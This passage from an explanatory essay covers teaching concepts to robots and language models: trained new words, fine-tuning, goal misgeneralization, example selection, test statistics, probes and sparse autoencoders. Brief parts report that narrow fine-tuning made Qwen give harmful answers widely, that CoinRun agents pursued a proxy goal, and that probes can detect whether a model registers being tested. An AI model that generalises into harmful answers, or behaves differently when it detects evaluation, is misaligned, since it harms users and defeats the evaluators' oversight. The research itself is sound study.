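Africa and Holmes looked for the same thing in their models' internal activity. They compared the effect of their new word with the effects of about 1,000 typed prompts, mostly single random tokens. Before any fine-tuning, typed text could push each model at least as far in the new word's direction as the word itself did. In two of the three models, the state the new word produced was also no more isolated than those produced by typed text. That state moved beyond the range of typed text only after the researchers fine-tuned those models with the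 word in place.

A theoretical argument also supports pointing. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, and every bias was equally common. The ideal predictor for such data starts at 50% heads and moves towards the observed proportion. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a few input vectors placed before the flips. Six vectors were enough for optimal predictions of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

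The vectors could not do this for a coin that is equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time. The best prediction for this coin is 68% heads after one head and 80% after ten heads in a row. A predictor that treats every bias as equally likely gives 67% and 92%. Showing it three heads and three tails beforehand lowers the second figure to 78%, which is close to correct, but also lowers the first to 56%. A prompt can change which biases such a predictor expects, but cannot limit it to two. Changing the weights solved the problem.

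The same experiments also provide the best evidence against a simple account of pointing. Trained vectors made even untrained networks with random weights predict coin flips well. A trained vector can therefore achieve some of its effect by exploiting the network's machinery rather than by selecting a learned ability. Genewein and colleagues don't know how large this contribution is, and predicting coin flips is very different from using a concept like fragility.

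In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) come closest to teaching a frozen language model something new. They first trained a small model on seven operations on digits, such as adding 1 to each digit or replacing odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0. Then they froze it and trained new words for two more operations, using 20 embeddings for each. The model learned one of these, replacing odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, almost perfectly, but it is only a combination of two old operations. For example, adding 1 to each digit of 472 gives 583, and the old odd–even rule then gives 101, the correct answer.

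The other new operation moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. No sequence of the seven practised operations does this for every number. The model again used the new word almost perfectly on the kinds of problem in the word's lessons, and accuracy averaged 72% when the researchers combined it with an operation they had left out of those lessons. This looks more like teaching, although the model was trained on a great deal of ordinary text before the researchers trained it on digits, and it may have learned from that text how to copy symbols in a different order. Berthon and colleagues say that a frozen model must already contain the circuits that a new task needs.

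For "~softland", the person could describe the glasses at length and ask the frozen model to sort some unfamiliar ones. If it sorts them correctly, the new word is just a convenient pointer to a distinction the model already has. If it fails, the description may be poor or the model may lack the distinction. Probes or concept vectors, which look for a distinction in the network's internal activity, could help to tell which. If the model lacks the distinction, training would still find the embedding that best fits the examples, which might point to "thin glass" instead.

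### Changing the weights instead

Fine-tuning can give a model a distinction that its frozen weights don't compute. Park and colleagues used a common form called LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the frozen ones. Their version trained 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a new word. The new words still did better on both concepts, and the model fine-tuned for short answers gave longer answers on average than the original model.

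This result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated the same sentences until it reached the length limit, which raised its average answer length. Its median answer was short, at 75.5 words. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the same training settings for both methods and did not look for the best ones for fine-tuning.

Berthon and colleagues found that LoRA taught a model new digit operations as well as new words did. But it was the worst of the methods they compared when the model had to combine those operations with one missing from the lessons. They suggest that LoRA has enough capacity to fit the particular combinations in the lessons instead of learning the operation itself. Giving the new words more capacity had a similar effect. With more than 20 embeddings per word, accuracy stayed high on familiar combinations but fell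 on unfamiliar ones.

New words trained separately can also work together without further training. Berthon and colleagues taught a small Llama model two new words, each for writing short texts that illustrate a particular form of argument. With both words in the prompt, the model could usually write a text that contained both forms. Versions trained with LoRA instead did well only on the form they had learned, and there was no simple way to merge them.

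Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to existing words. Africa and Holmes trained a small LoRA on the lessons for their new word, but replaced the word with an ordinary English sentence about giving dangerous sports advice. Although the lessons taught only this narrow concept, Qwen then gave harmful answers to 75% of a set of general questions unrelated to sport when given that sentence as its instruction, up from 5% before the lessons. Someone who fine-tunes a household robot's model on the word "fragile" would have to check how it responds to every other request containing that word, whereas a new word such as "~softland" affects only the requests that include it.

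## Choosing examples that tell the concept from a proxy

If a rival feature fits every example as well as the intended concept does, the system may learn either one, and more examples of the same kind won't help. For instance, a new word meant for "~softland" glasses may end up meaning "thin glass". The same can happen when teaching with labelled scenes, feature traces or demonstrations.

### Rules that fit every example

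In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that examples alone can never remove this problem. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before a certain date and find green, and to blue things that nobody examines before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second rule implies that emeralds not examined before that date are blue. A similar rule for fragility would be "fragile if the teacher showed it and called it fragile, otherwise sturdy". No finite lesson eliminates all such rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others from the start. Goodman thought that people favour words like "green" because those words have a long record of use in successful predictions.

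Neural networks tend to favour features that are easy to compute. This helps them avoid rules like "grue", but it also leads them to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to compute than the concept. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The character starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the trained network still steered the character skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

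In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained network with a simple script that always moves right and sometimes jumps. The script bumped into the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the network reached it in 59.1%. The network probably did slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

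A little variation in the training levels fixed the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was also enough, and the network then found coins anywhere.

Other games needed more examples that separate the goal from the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained networks to guide a mouse through three kinds of maze, each with its own proxy, such as "go to the corner" instead of "go to the cheese". With ordinary training, the networks learned the goal only when about 10% of the mazes separated it from the proxy in two of the three cases, and about 1% in the other. The researchers attribute this to training never reaching a perfect score. Suppose scores run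 from 0 to 1 and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. If 1% of the mazes separate the goal from the proxy, a network that ignores the cheese in those mazes lowers its average by at most 0.01, so it can pass as fully trained. Similarly, one egg among several hundred wine glasses might have little effect on what a robot arm learns.

### Which objects eliminate which features

Suppose a teacher wants a robot arm to learn "fragile" and has shown it several wine glasses. The features "transparent", "thin" and "kept in the cupboard" fit all of them too. An object eliminates one of these rivals if the rival gives a different answer from the teacher's:

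| Object | Fragile | Transparent | Thin | Kept in the cupboard | Rivals eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine glass | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| glass paperweight | no | yes | no | no | transparent |
| egg | yes | no | yes | no | transparent, kept in the cupboard |
| plastic tumbler | no | yes | yes | yes | all three |

Another dozen wine glasses would not rule out any of the rival concepts. The egg and the paperweight together still leave "thin" as a possible meaning. The tumbler rules out all three rivals by itself, because it shares everything with the wine glass except fragility.

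The teacher can never list every rival rule, though. The rule "made of glass" also sorts a wine glass and a plastic tumbler correctly, but either the egg or the paperweight would eliminate it. The rule "thin and not made of plastic" sorts all four objects correctly, so an arm could learn it and treat a steel mixing bowl as fragile until the teacher added one to the lesson.

The tumbler is also a useful example only if the arm can tell it from a glass one, and it can't do that with a depth camera alone. If the training error stays high on a pair like this, the arm may need another sensor rather than more examples.

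Suppose the teacher is teaching personal space and has only shown the arm coming too close to someone sitting at the table. This also fits proxies such as "near a chair", "near a seated person" and "near any large object". If the arm passes an empty chair and the teacher says this is fine, that rules out "near a chair" and "near any large object", but not "near a seated person". If the arm passes a standing person at the same distance and the teacher objects, that rules out "near a chair" and "near a seated person", but not "near any large object", so the teacher needs both examples to rule out all three.

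In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) proved that finding the shortest lesson is equivalent to minimum set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Each example covers the rivals it eliminates, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover them all. With many rivals, the exact answer can take impractically long to compute. Always choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals usually gives a reasonably short lesson.

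### Two examples, seven questions or 150 random cases

Goldman and Kearns measure how hard a set of concepts is to teach by its teaching dimension:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min |T| over T in 𝒯(c))

C is the set of concepts the learner considers, c is the one being taught, and 𝒯(c) contains every lesson that fits c and no other concept in C. |T| is the number of examples in a lesson T. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest sufficient lesson for the concept that needs the most examples. The learner can use any method that yields a rule consistent with the whole lesson.

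Suppose the arm already measures distance correctly and only has to learn how close is too close. It considers whole-number distances from 1 to 100 cm, and the person's limit is 30 cm. A teacher needs only two examples, "29 cm is too close" and "30 cm is fine", and would need no more if there were a million distances. If the arm asks the questions, it can start at 50 cm, halve the remaining range each time, and need at most seven questions (log₂ 100 is about 6.6). Random examples determine the limit only once both 29 and 30 cm have come up. This takes 150 examples on average, 50 until one of the two appears and 100 more until the other does.

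Learning an approximate limit takes fewer random examples than learning an exact one, but still far more than if a teacher chooses the examples or the learner asks questions. For an error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives figures of two examples chosen by a teacher, about ten questions or about 1,000 random examples. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random examples grows in proportion to 1/error, while the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/error. Halving the error therefore doubles the number of random examples but adds only one question.

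Some concepts can't be taught with only a few examples. Suppose a household has twelve glasses, and the arm considers the rule "all of them are fragile" along with twelve rules of the form "all of them except this one". To teach that all are fragile, the owner has to show every glass, because each one rules out only the rule that makes an exception of it. If one glass is sturdy, the owner can teach the correct rule by showing just that glass.

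Lessons are much shorter when a concept is a combination of a few properties. Goldman and Kearns show that r + 2 examples are enough if only r properties matter. The teacher gives two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant property, then r negative examples that each change one relevant property.

### How people choose examples

*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) compared this ideal with how people teach. In the study, 24 people taught the robot Simon the concept "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. Each of the two pieces had a colour, a shape and a size. Only three of these six properties mattered, so five examples would have been enough. In an ideal lesson, the number of rules that still fit falls from 64 after the first example to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

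Of the 24 people, 22 sensibly started with a house. But only two changed all three irrelevant properties at once while keeping the example a house. Only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been, and most people stopped while several rules still fitted their examples. In a second experiment, people taught much faster after the researchers explained the ideal strategy. Cakmak and Thomaz conclude that a robot could help most with choosing negative examples.

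People also avoid borderline cases. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. They first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable, then showed some to the robot. In theory, two photographs would have been enough, one on each side of the boundary, but people used about eight on average. Twenty started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable, and none with an object near the boundary. Most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

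This makes sense if the learner doesn't yet know which feature matters. Khan and colleagues model a learner that considers many features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks at random among the rules that fit. Each rule uses one feature and a cut-off. The correct rule has its cut-off at ½. After one positive example with the value a on the relevant feature and one negative example with the value b, the expected error is:

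R = ((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

Here c is the total amount by which the two examples differ in the irrelevant features. When c is 1 and both examples are very close to the boundary, the error is 50%, because almost every rule that fits uses an irrelevant feature. With the clearest possible examples (a = 1 and b = 0), the error is still 37.5%.

A better lesson uses two examples that are identical in every irrelevant feature. In the formula, c is then 0, and a pair at 0.51 and 0.49 brings the error down to 0.5%. To teach personal space this way, a teacher can hold a mug at a fixed height and move it from 29 to 30 cm away from the same person. Fragility is harder to teach this way because objects that differ only in how easily they break are rare, though a glass tumbler and a plastic one from the same mould come close.

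Real teachers also lack information that the theory assumes they have. In Goldman and Kearns's model, the teacher knows every rule the learner might be considering. The person in the kitchen can't see whether the arm's network is relying on the distance to their face or the angle of the arm's wrist. They may not have an exact limit in mind either, and their answers about 29 and 30 cm might change from day to day.

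### Asking where trained models disagree

Since the person can't see the rivals, a program can try to find them. Separately trained networks may all share the same proxy, so *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with several outputs, called heads, that each give their own answer. Every head has to fit the labelled examples. Training also makes the heads' answers as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the system. Training them to give opposite answers would not work, because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature.

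In the researchers' illustration, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The program then scores each unlabelled photograph x by how much the heads disagree:

D(x) = Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|

The sum runs over all pairs of heads, and f_i(x) is head i's answer. A person labels the photographs with the highest scores, such as one of a cow in a desert, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In tests where a proxy matched the original labels perfectly, this method did better with four new labels than two standard fine-tuning methods did with 128.

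The method can still miss the most useful example. Suppose a kitchen robot is being taught "fragile", but its three heads have learned "transparent", "thin" and "kept in the cupboard". For the egg, they output 0, 1 and 0, so the disagreement is 2. It is also 2 for the paperweight, but it is 0 for the plastic tumbler because all three heads output 1. The program requests labels for the egg and the paperweight, and keeps "thin" because it fits both. It never requests a label for the tumbler, which would show that all three heads are wrong. Disagreement helps to choose among the rules that the heads have learned, but it can't reveal that none of them is the right concept. The teacher should therefore choose some examples too.

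Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their program, which uses a company's proprietary algorithm, processed 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards. It produced two possible goals, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, and could show a person a picture of each. Once the coin was chosen and the network had trained further, it reached the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. A version that pursued both goals without human input reached it in 65.4%.

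A program can find useful examples without asking a person if the correct score is known for every example, as when a game designer can supply it for any maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their networks more often on mazes where the networks' score fell furthest below the best achievable one. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, this prevented the error when only 1% of the available mazes separated the goal from the proxy, while ordinary training needed about 10%. It worked less well when the program had to estimate the best achievable score and got it wrong. Only the person can say whether the arm came too close to their face, so teaching that concept still requires asking them.

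### Testing on cases the teacher did not choose

A teacher who didn't think of eggs during the lesson probably won't think of them when writing the test, so someone else should choose the test cases, preferably without knowing which examples the teacher used. The test cases must also stay out of the lesson. If the teacher corrects the robot using its mistakes on the test, those cases become part of the lesson, and the next test needs new ones.

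Testing a system on examples set aside from the original set is not enough to show whether it learned the concept or a proxy, because those examples contain the same proxies. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the sound of liquid, using recordings of liquid in which a woman was also speaking. Its score was the share of sounds it classified correctly, averaged over liquid and other sounds, so guessing would score about 0.5. It scored 0.847 on new recordings of the same kind, but only 0.579 on recordings of liquid without the speech, where a classifier trained without the speech scored 0.829. Wind in recordings of birds had a similar but smaller effect. A ticking clock in recordings of dogs made no significant difference, so a property that accompanies the concept doesn't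 always become a proxy.

To find out which property the robot's judgement depends on, the tester should change one property at a time. The judgement should change if the tester replaces a wine glass with a plastic copy, but not if the tester moves the glass from the cupboard to the table or paints it opaque. If the tester changes all three properties at once and the robot makes a mistake, the tester can't tell which property caused it. Researchers who look inside networks use pairs of nearly identical images for the same reason.

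Changing one property at a time can miss rules that depend on a combination, such as "thin and not made of plastic", so the test should also include cases where all the properties vary together. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar order for showing people how a robot behaves. First only the important aspect changes, then only the others, then everything.

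Close variants can expose errors even in very capable models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. The score of Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

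Any model that makes occasional mistakes will do worse when it has to get 16 answers right, four to each of four versions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its repeated answers to the same version were nearly always all right or all wrong. Errors on different versions were much closer to independent. The model had a 97.5% chance of getting all four answers to one version right, so if the versions were fully independent, it would get all 16 right 90.4% of the time, close to the actual score.

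Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had one in only a single version. A tester who picked one version at random would miss such an error three times out of four. Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. A robot that has learned how people usually handle wine glasses could make the same kind of mistake with an unusually sturdy one.

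### What 300 correct answers establish

Suppose a robot judges 300 randomly chosen cases and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, so we can be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than about 1%. The limit after n correct answers with no mistakes is about 3/n, so 30 correct answers only show that the error rate is probably below 10%. One mistake in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

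This calculation applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If the tester took all 300 objects from a cupboard with no eggs in it, the result doesn't apply to eggs. Even a random sample can miss a rare but serious problem. Suppose 0.5% of the objects a robot arm handles are eggs, and it breaks every one but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 random cases without an error (0.995³⁰⁰). The tester should therefore add a separate set for each kind of object that seems likely to cause trouble, such as a set of 30 eggs, which would reveal this problem at once.

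The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred photographs of ten glasses are closer to ten cases than to 300. Similarly, many comparisons from one feature trace contain far less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If a test uses four versions of each case, the tester should count each group of four as one case.

Repeated testing can also mislead. If a team tries 20 versions of a robot, each with an error rate of 1%, about one will get through 300 cases without a mistake by luck. The team should test the chosen version again on new cases before relying on the result.

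### When the person is the only standard

All of these calculations assume that someone knows the right answers. Kelly and colleagues could check their human participants' answers as well as the models'. When people got the original questions wrong, a reviewer blamed the person in 244 of 248 cases and the question in the other four. But no reviewer can tell someone that they are wrong about how close feels too close when the concept is personal space. The experiments with feature traces avoided this problem by giving people a formula to teach, but an owner teaching their own preference has no formula to compare with.

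Khan and colleagues used each participant's own judgements as the standard. Participants rated and labelled every object before they started teaching, and they did not have to agree with one another. Collecting the answers first is also good practice for testing, because a person who has already seen the robot's judgement may go along with it.

However, people don't always answer consistently. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded questions about values, people gave consistent answers about 85% of the time. Suppose the same is true of yes-or-no questions about personal space, and each answer has the same independent chance of matching the person's settled view. That chance is then about 92%, since two answers agree when both match the settled view or neither does, and 0.92² + 0.08² is roughly 0.85. Even a robot that had learned the settled view perfectly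 would disagree with about 25 of the person's 300 answers.

Asking every question twice, some days apart, removes most of this noise. The person would give the same answer both times in about 255 of the 300 cases, and only about two of those answers would differ from their settled view. The other 45 cases show where the person has no firm opinion and the arm should keep the greater distance. But asking twice will not reveal a mistake the person makes consistently, for example because a photograph makes the arm look further away than it is. Some of the test should therefore take place beside the real arm, with the arm moving slowly and not holding a knife.

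Bobu and Peng argue that the people who interact with a robot ultimately judge its success. In a household, these people may want different things. The owner may have taught the arm to pass 30 cm from a face, while a visitor wants it to stay a metre away. We can't use the owner's 300 answers to bound how often the arm will come too close to the visitor.

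## Looking for the concept inside the system

A test on new cases measures how often a robot judges correctly, but not what it bases its judgements on. Such a test also does not work on a robot that registers a distinction internally but cannot express it. Researchers can instead examine the numbers that the robot's neural network computes between the camera image and the output. If a simple rule can use these numbers to sort fragile objects from sturdy ones, the network contains information about fragility, or about something that usually goes along with it.

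### From examples to a direction

To look for "fragile", a researcher collects images of fragile and sturdy objects, runs each one through the network, and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers. The researcher then trains a probe on these lists. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the object as fragile if the total is above a threshold. The weights describe a direction in the network's activity, called the concept vector.

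The simplest way to find a concept vector is to subtract the average activity for sturdy objects from the average for fragile ones. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (3, 2) for fragile objects and (1, 1) for sturdy ones. The concept vector is (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 5.5, which can serve as the threshold. A new object with the activity (2, 3) scores 7, so the probe classifies it as fragile. Many researchers instead train a classifier, adjusting its weights to fit the labels as well as possible.

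Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept vectors as part of a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It measures how sensitive an image classifier's answer is to a concept that a user defines with example pictures, even if nobody thought of the concept during training. For an image x, the sensitivity is:

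S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

Here z is the network's activity for the image, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and h is the network's score for a class such as "zebra". ∇h(z) lists how fast that score changes as each number in z increases. If ∇h(z) is (3, −1) and v for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), then S, their dot product, is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. A small step in the "striped" direction would therefore raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

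Kim and colleagues found that in two widely used classifiers, stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine", but also that the concept "female" mattered for "apron". Thirty pictures of each concept were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell". To check TCAV against a known answer, they trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which had relied on the text, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results.

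But even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training about 500 times with different random pictures as the contrast, and reject the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. This removes vectors that are mostly noise, but not vectors that consistently represent the wrong thing. When the researchers used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector includes what chief executives wear.

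### When the probe learns the answer itself

A probe itself learns, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always have tag 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo could not represent the invented tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tag for each word.

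| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The larger neural network did almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. The real tag for "love" can be noun or verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the tags are meaningful.

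However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. For example, no linear probe could have read fragility from the robot whose features were closeness and "exactly one of closeness and fragility".

### A score of 95% without the concept

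Testing a probe on new objects catches memorisation, but not a proxy that the new objects share with the old ones. Suppose a researcher trains a "fragile" probe on objects from a kitchen where 95% of the fragile things are transparent and only 5% of the sturdy ones are. The probe ends up reading nothing but transparency. It is right about fragile objects that are transparent and sturdy objects that are opaque, and wrong about all the others:

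| Test set | Fragile, transparent | Fragile, opaque | Sturdy, transparent | Sturdy, opaque | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same mix as in training | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

On the balanced set, the probe does no better than chance. Testing a probe therefore requires at least a balanced set, as does testing a robot's judgements.

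Even a balanced set can fail to reveal that a probe mixes the concept with the proxy. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple example, adapted here to kitchen objects. Suppose a probe gives fragile objects a score of 1 and sturdy ones 0, then adds 0.6 if the object is transparent. A wine glass scores 1.6, an egg 1.0, a plastic tumbler 0.6 and a saucepan 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe classifies every object correctly. But painting the wine glass lowers its score to 1.0, although it breaks as easily as before. If a lesson made transparency more prominent in the network's activity and left fragility unchanged, the wine glass's score would rise and the lesson would look successful. To detect the mixture, the researcher has to change transparency alone and see whether the score changes.

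### A horse probe trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how far ordinary concept vectors depend on proxies. They trained linear probes on the activity inside ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they used 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The activity contained so many numbers that every probe classified all its training images correctly. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy.

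The researchers then built a deliberately wrong version of each probe. For "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. This probe was trained without any images of horses, so it could only have learned things that tend to accompany or resemble horses. Yet such probes averaged 74% at detecting the real objects, only seven points below the ordinary ones.

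The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. The method itself produces part of the 0.62, because the second probe was trained on the first probe's errors. Some false positives may also share real features with horses, as cows do, so pastures and fences may not account for all of the 74%. But when the researchers generated images that strongly activated the "car" vector, the images showed vegetation and pieces of road. Both became much less prominent when the researchers subtracted the part that the "car" vector shared with its wrong version.

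Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on images in which a random background replaces the original. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the object that comes from inside its outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's reading changes when the researchers flip the image, remove its colour, add noise or replace the background.

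| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe did little better than guessing. The probes trained on outlines did worse on normal images but lost less when the background changed. Using the same weights at every position also helped, probably because it leaves fewer ways to fit accidental patterns. The "building" probe, for example, responded to the upper corners of images, possibly as a sign of sky.

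A cut-out horse on a random background is an odd picture, so some of the drop may come from ResNet50 itself having more trouble with it. The robustness measure is less informative on its own. It is calculated as

R = 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

and averaged over images, where Δz is the change in activity after an alteration such as a flip. R is 1 when the change is perpendicular to the concept vector. All the probes scored above 0.9, but with thousands of numbers in the activity, even a random vector would be nearly perpendicular to most changes.

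Still, a step in the "dog" direction raised ResNet50's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. The ordinary vector seems to contain the concept along with much of what usually surrounds it.

### Choosing between equally accurate probes

Klein tested for such mixtures in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of probes predicted whether the writer of a restaurant review liked the service. In the training reviews, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, this difference moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When Klein changed only the gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses, the occupation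 score moved by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations, again among equally accurate probes.

The cause was mainly the examples used to train the probe. In natural product reviews, writing in the first person is almost unrelated to liking the product. When Klein selected training reviews in which the two went together, the probes learned the association. When the two were unrelated in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that probes for sentence properties such as tense and sentiment stayed reliable up to a correlation of 0.5 between two properties in the training data, and got worse beyond that.

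Someone who can't find better training data can still choose a better probe. Klein picked the probe that did best on cases where the concept and the proxy disagreed. Wherever the most accurate probe was sensitive to the proxy, the chosen probe was less sensitive to it. Average accuracy fell by at most 0.012, on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. For "fragile", the researcher would pick the probe that does best on eggs and plastic tumblers.

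A vector can also reflect the wording of the examples used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied vectors meant to show whether a language model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers build these by comparing the model's activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in every combination, keeping the tasks identical. Vectors built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37. Depending on the wording, larger Qwen models appeared either more or less aware of being tested. More tasks could not fix this, but averaging over many wordings helped. A researcher who probes a language model for fragility should therefore vary the wording of the examples,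 using sentences such as "The vase is fragile", "The vase chips easily" and "Carry the vase with both hands".

### Finding features without labels

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. The individual units of a network are not much help in finding others, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to break the activity into more meaningful parts without any labels. It turns the activity x into a longer list z, in which almost every number is zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

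x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each z is a feature that gives the strength of that direction in the current input. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and m is its size. A common version trains by reducing this error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|

The first term is small when the rebuilt activity is accurate, and the second is small when few features are active. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as three times the first direction plus four times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as five times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. Researchers hope that directions chosen this way correspond to concepts. To name a feature, a person or a language model examines the inputs that activate it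 most, such as texts about the Byzantine Empire.

An ordinary probe is usually better than a sparse autoencoder for finding a concept known in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise a comparison on 113 text classification tasks, in which classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers using the network's activity directly. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. A teacher could look for unexpected proxies by checking which of an autoencoder's features are active whenever a robot wrongly treats an object as fragile.

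One concept may also be spread over many features. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, reading a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a physics network, a linear probe could predict one kind of error well, although no single autoencoder feature passed the researchers' tests for it.

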